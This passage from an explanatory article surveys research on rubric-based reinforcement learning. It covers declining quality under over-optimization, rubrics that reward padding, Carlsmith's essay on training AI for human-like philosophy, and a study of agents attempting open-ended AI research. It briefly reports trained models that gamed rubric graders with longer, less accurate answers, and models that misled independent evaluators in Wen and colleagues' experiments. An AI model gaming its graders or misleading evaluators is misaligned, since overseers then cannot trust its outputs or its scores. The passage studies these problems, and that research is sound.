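| Test | Best score, ordinary training | Late average, ordinary training | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ending ordinary training at its best point would have given better results than continuing with dropout, especially in science. However, it is hard to know when to stop, because the training score keeps rising and the independent judge costs 20 times as much per token.

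Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that takes fewer resources to compute. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability that the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability stops rising when the model stops learning to do without the rubric what it can do with it. In all four main runs, the probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

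### What a rubric leaves out

Even with a perfect grader, the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong grader, with and without the medical rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

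On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, which a model can supply by adding text. Less than 9% went to things an answer should avoid or get right. Listing what a good answer mentions is also much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

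The judges without rubrics were also language models, and a bias against long answers may have influenced their overall verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once. But the longer answers also contained more incorrect claims, so style alone doesn't explain the decline.

Better rubrics can fix part of this by penalising errors and padding. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed programs to check criteria where possible, and shows the grader only the material needed for each criterion. A program can count the words in an essay or check that a quotation appears in the source. For an argument about free will, a rubric can cover whether the writer defines "free", considers an objection and replies to it. The most important question is whether the reply works, and a criterion such as "the reply is convincing" still leaves that judgement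 to the grader.

### Philosophy without an answer key

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith asks what training would have to achieve in a field like this. He works at the AI company Anthropic but is giving his own views. He says that philosophy helps people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AI systems will often have to do the same.

His main example is manipulation. Most people would agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but they disagree about emotional rhetoric. An AI system that could predict a person's reaction to every possible phrasing would face much stranger cases. It couldn't always ask for guidance, because the situation might be too complicated to explain. Or the person might say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so choosing the wording would itself be a form of influence.

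Carlsmith says a system needs both the *capability* to do philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and the *disposition* to do that kind of philosophy rather than another. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable eventually and worries more about disposition. He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions, such as whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, may have no answer that every rational being would reach.

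Feedback is even scarcer here than in other fields that rely on judgement. A model can practise forecasting on next month's events, even though nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2040. In ethics, we can observe which views become popular, but that doesn't show they are right. Carlsmith suggests training on excellent examples, especially of people applying a principle to a real decision, and on related skills such as logic, law and forecasting. He also hopes that AI systems can help people evaluate arguments they couldn't assess alone. He thinks not everything depends on these efforts succeeding, because it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives.

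One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks this understates the difficulty. Human feedback is slow and expensive and has no firm standard, and people's judgements may not be reliable when a far more capable system is optimising for their approval. A system could also look competent at philosophy while missing important parts of it. Imitation is difficult too, because philosophers disagree so much that much of what they have written must be wrong. Copying all of their traditions would reproduce the disagreement, and choosing one to copy would impose it on everyone else.

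People in related forum discussions disagree about whether to reward answers for being plausible. Some see no real alternative, since even a person thinking alone keeps the ideas that seem right. Others reply that people can come to find incompatible philosophies plausible, depending on where they start, so plausibility is weak evidence of truth. They would rather train the system some other way and use plausibility only to catch errors.

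The rubric experiments give some support for separating the two roles. The independent judges noticed the decline at least partly because the model had not been trained to score well with them. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the models misled evaluators who had also taken no part in the training, probably because the evaluators shared weaknesses with whatever had produced the training scores. A judge that only catches errors also leaves open what the model should learn from.

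### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

One hope is that a model can learn to reason where answers can be checked and then apply the same habits elsewhere. Testing a claim against a counterexample helps in both mathematics and ethics, and going back after a failed approach helps in almost any research. This hope is partly why Carlsmith recommends training on related skills.

There is good evidence that training in one checkable field can improve performance in another. For example, Critique-Coder got better at logic puzzles after training on programming. But a program can check answers to logic puzzles too, so this doesn't show that the gains extend to fields where answers cannot be checked, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero got worse at following instructions as it improved at mathematics.

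Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested leading systems on questions without an answer key. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers on AI, gave it to an *agent* (a language model that can run programs and use the web), and had researchers who wrote the original papers review the result as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle.

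The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

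The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but discarded them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then argued from those failures that no good method of that type existed. Both had more than half their model budget left at the end. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a new approach.

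The agents could therefore carry out a search but were poor at judging when to continue, when to give up and what would count as an answer. Those decisions are central to reasoning as Nwadike and colleagues define it. Researchers cannot check whether an idea has had a fair trial the way programmers can check whether a program is finished by running unit tests.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers say they doubt AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

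The study also can't show how much checkable training contributed, because it didn't compare models with and without that training. Earlier trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing. This may mean that some reasoning skills carry over, but Kirgis and colleagues also revised the agents' software between the two sets of runs. A direct test would take one model before and after RL on mathematics and code, give both versions the same philosophical or research questions, and have experts compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Critics could search each argument for flaws first, so the experts wouldn't simply reward the more persuasive one.

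Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that a reliable AI reviewer might one day supply the scores for RL on research, since the automated reviews contained many of the same objections as the human experts' reviews. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.
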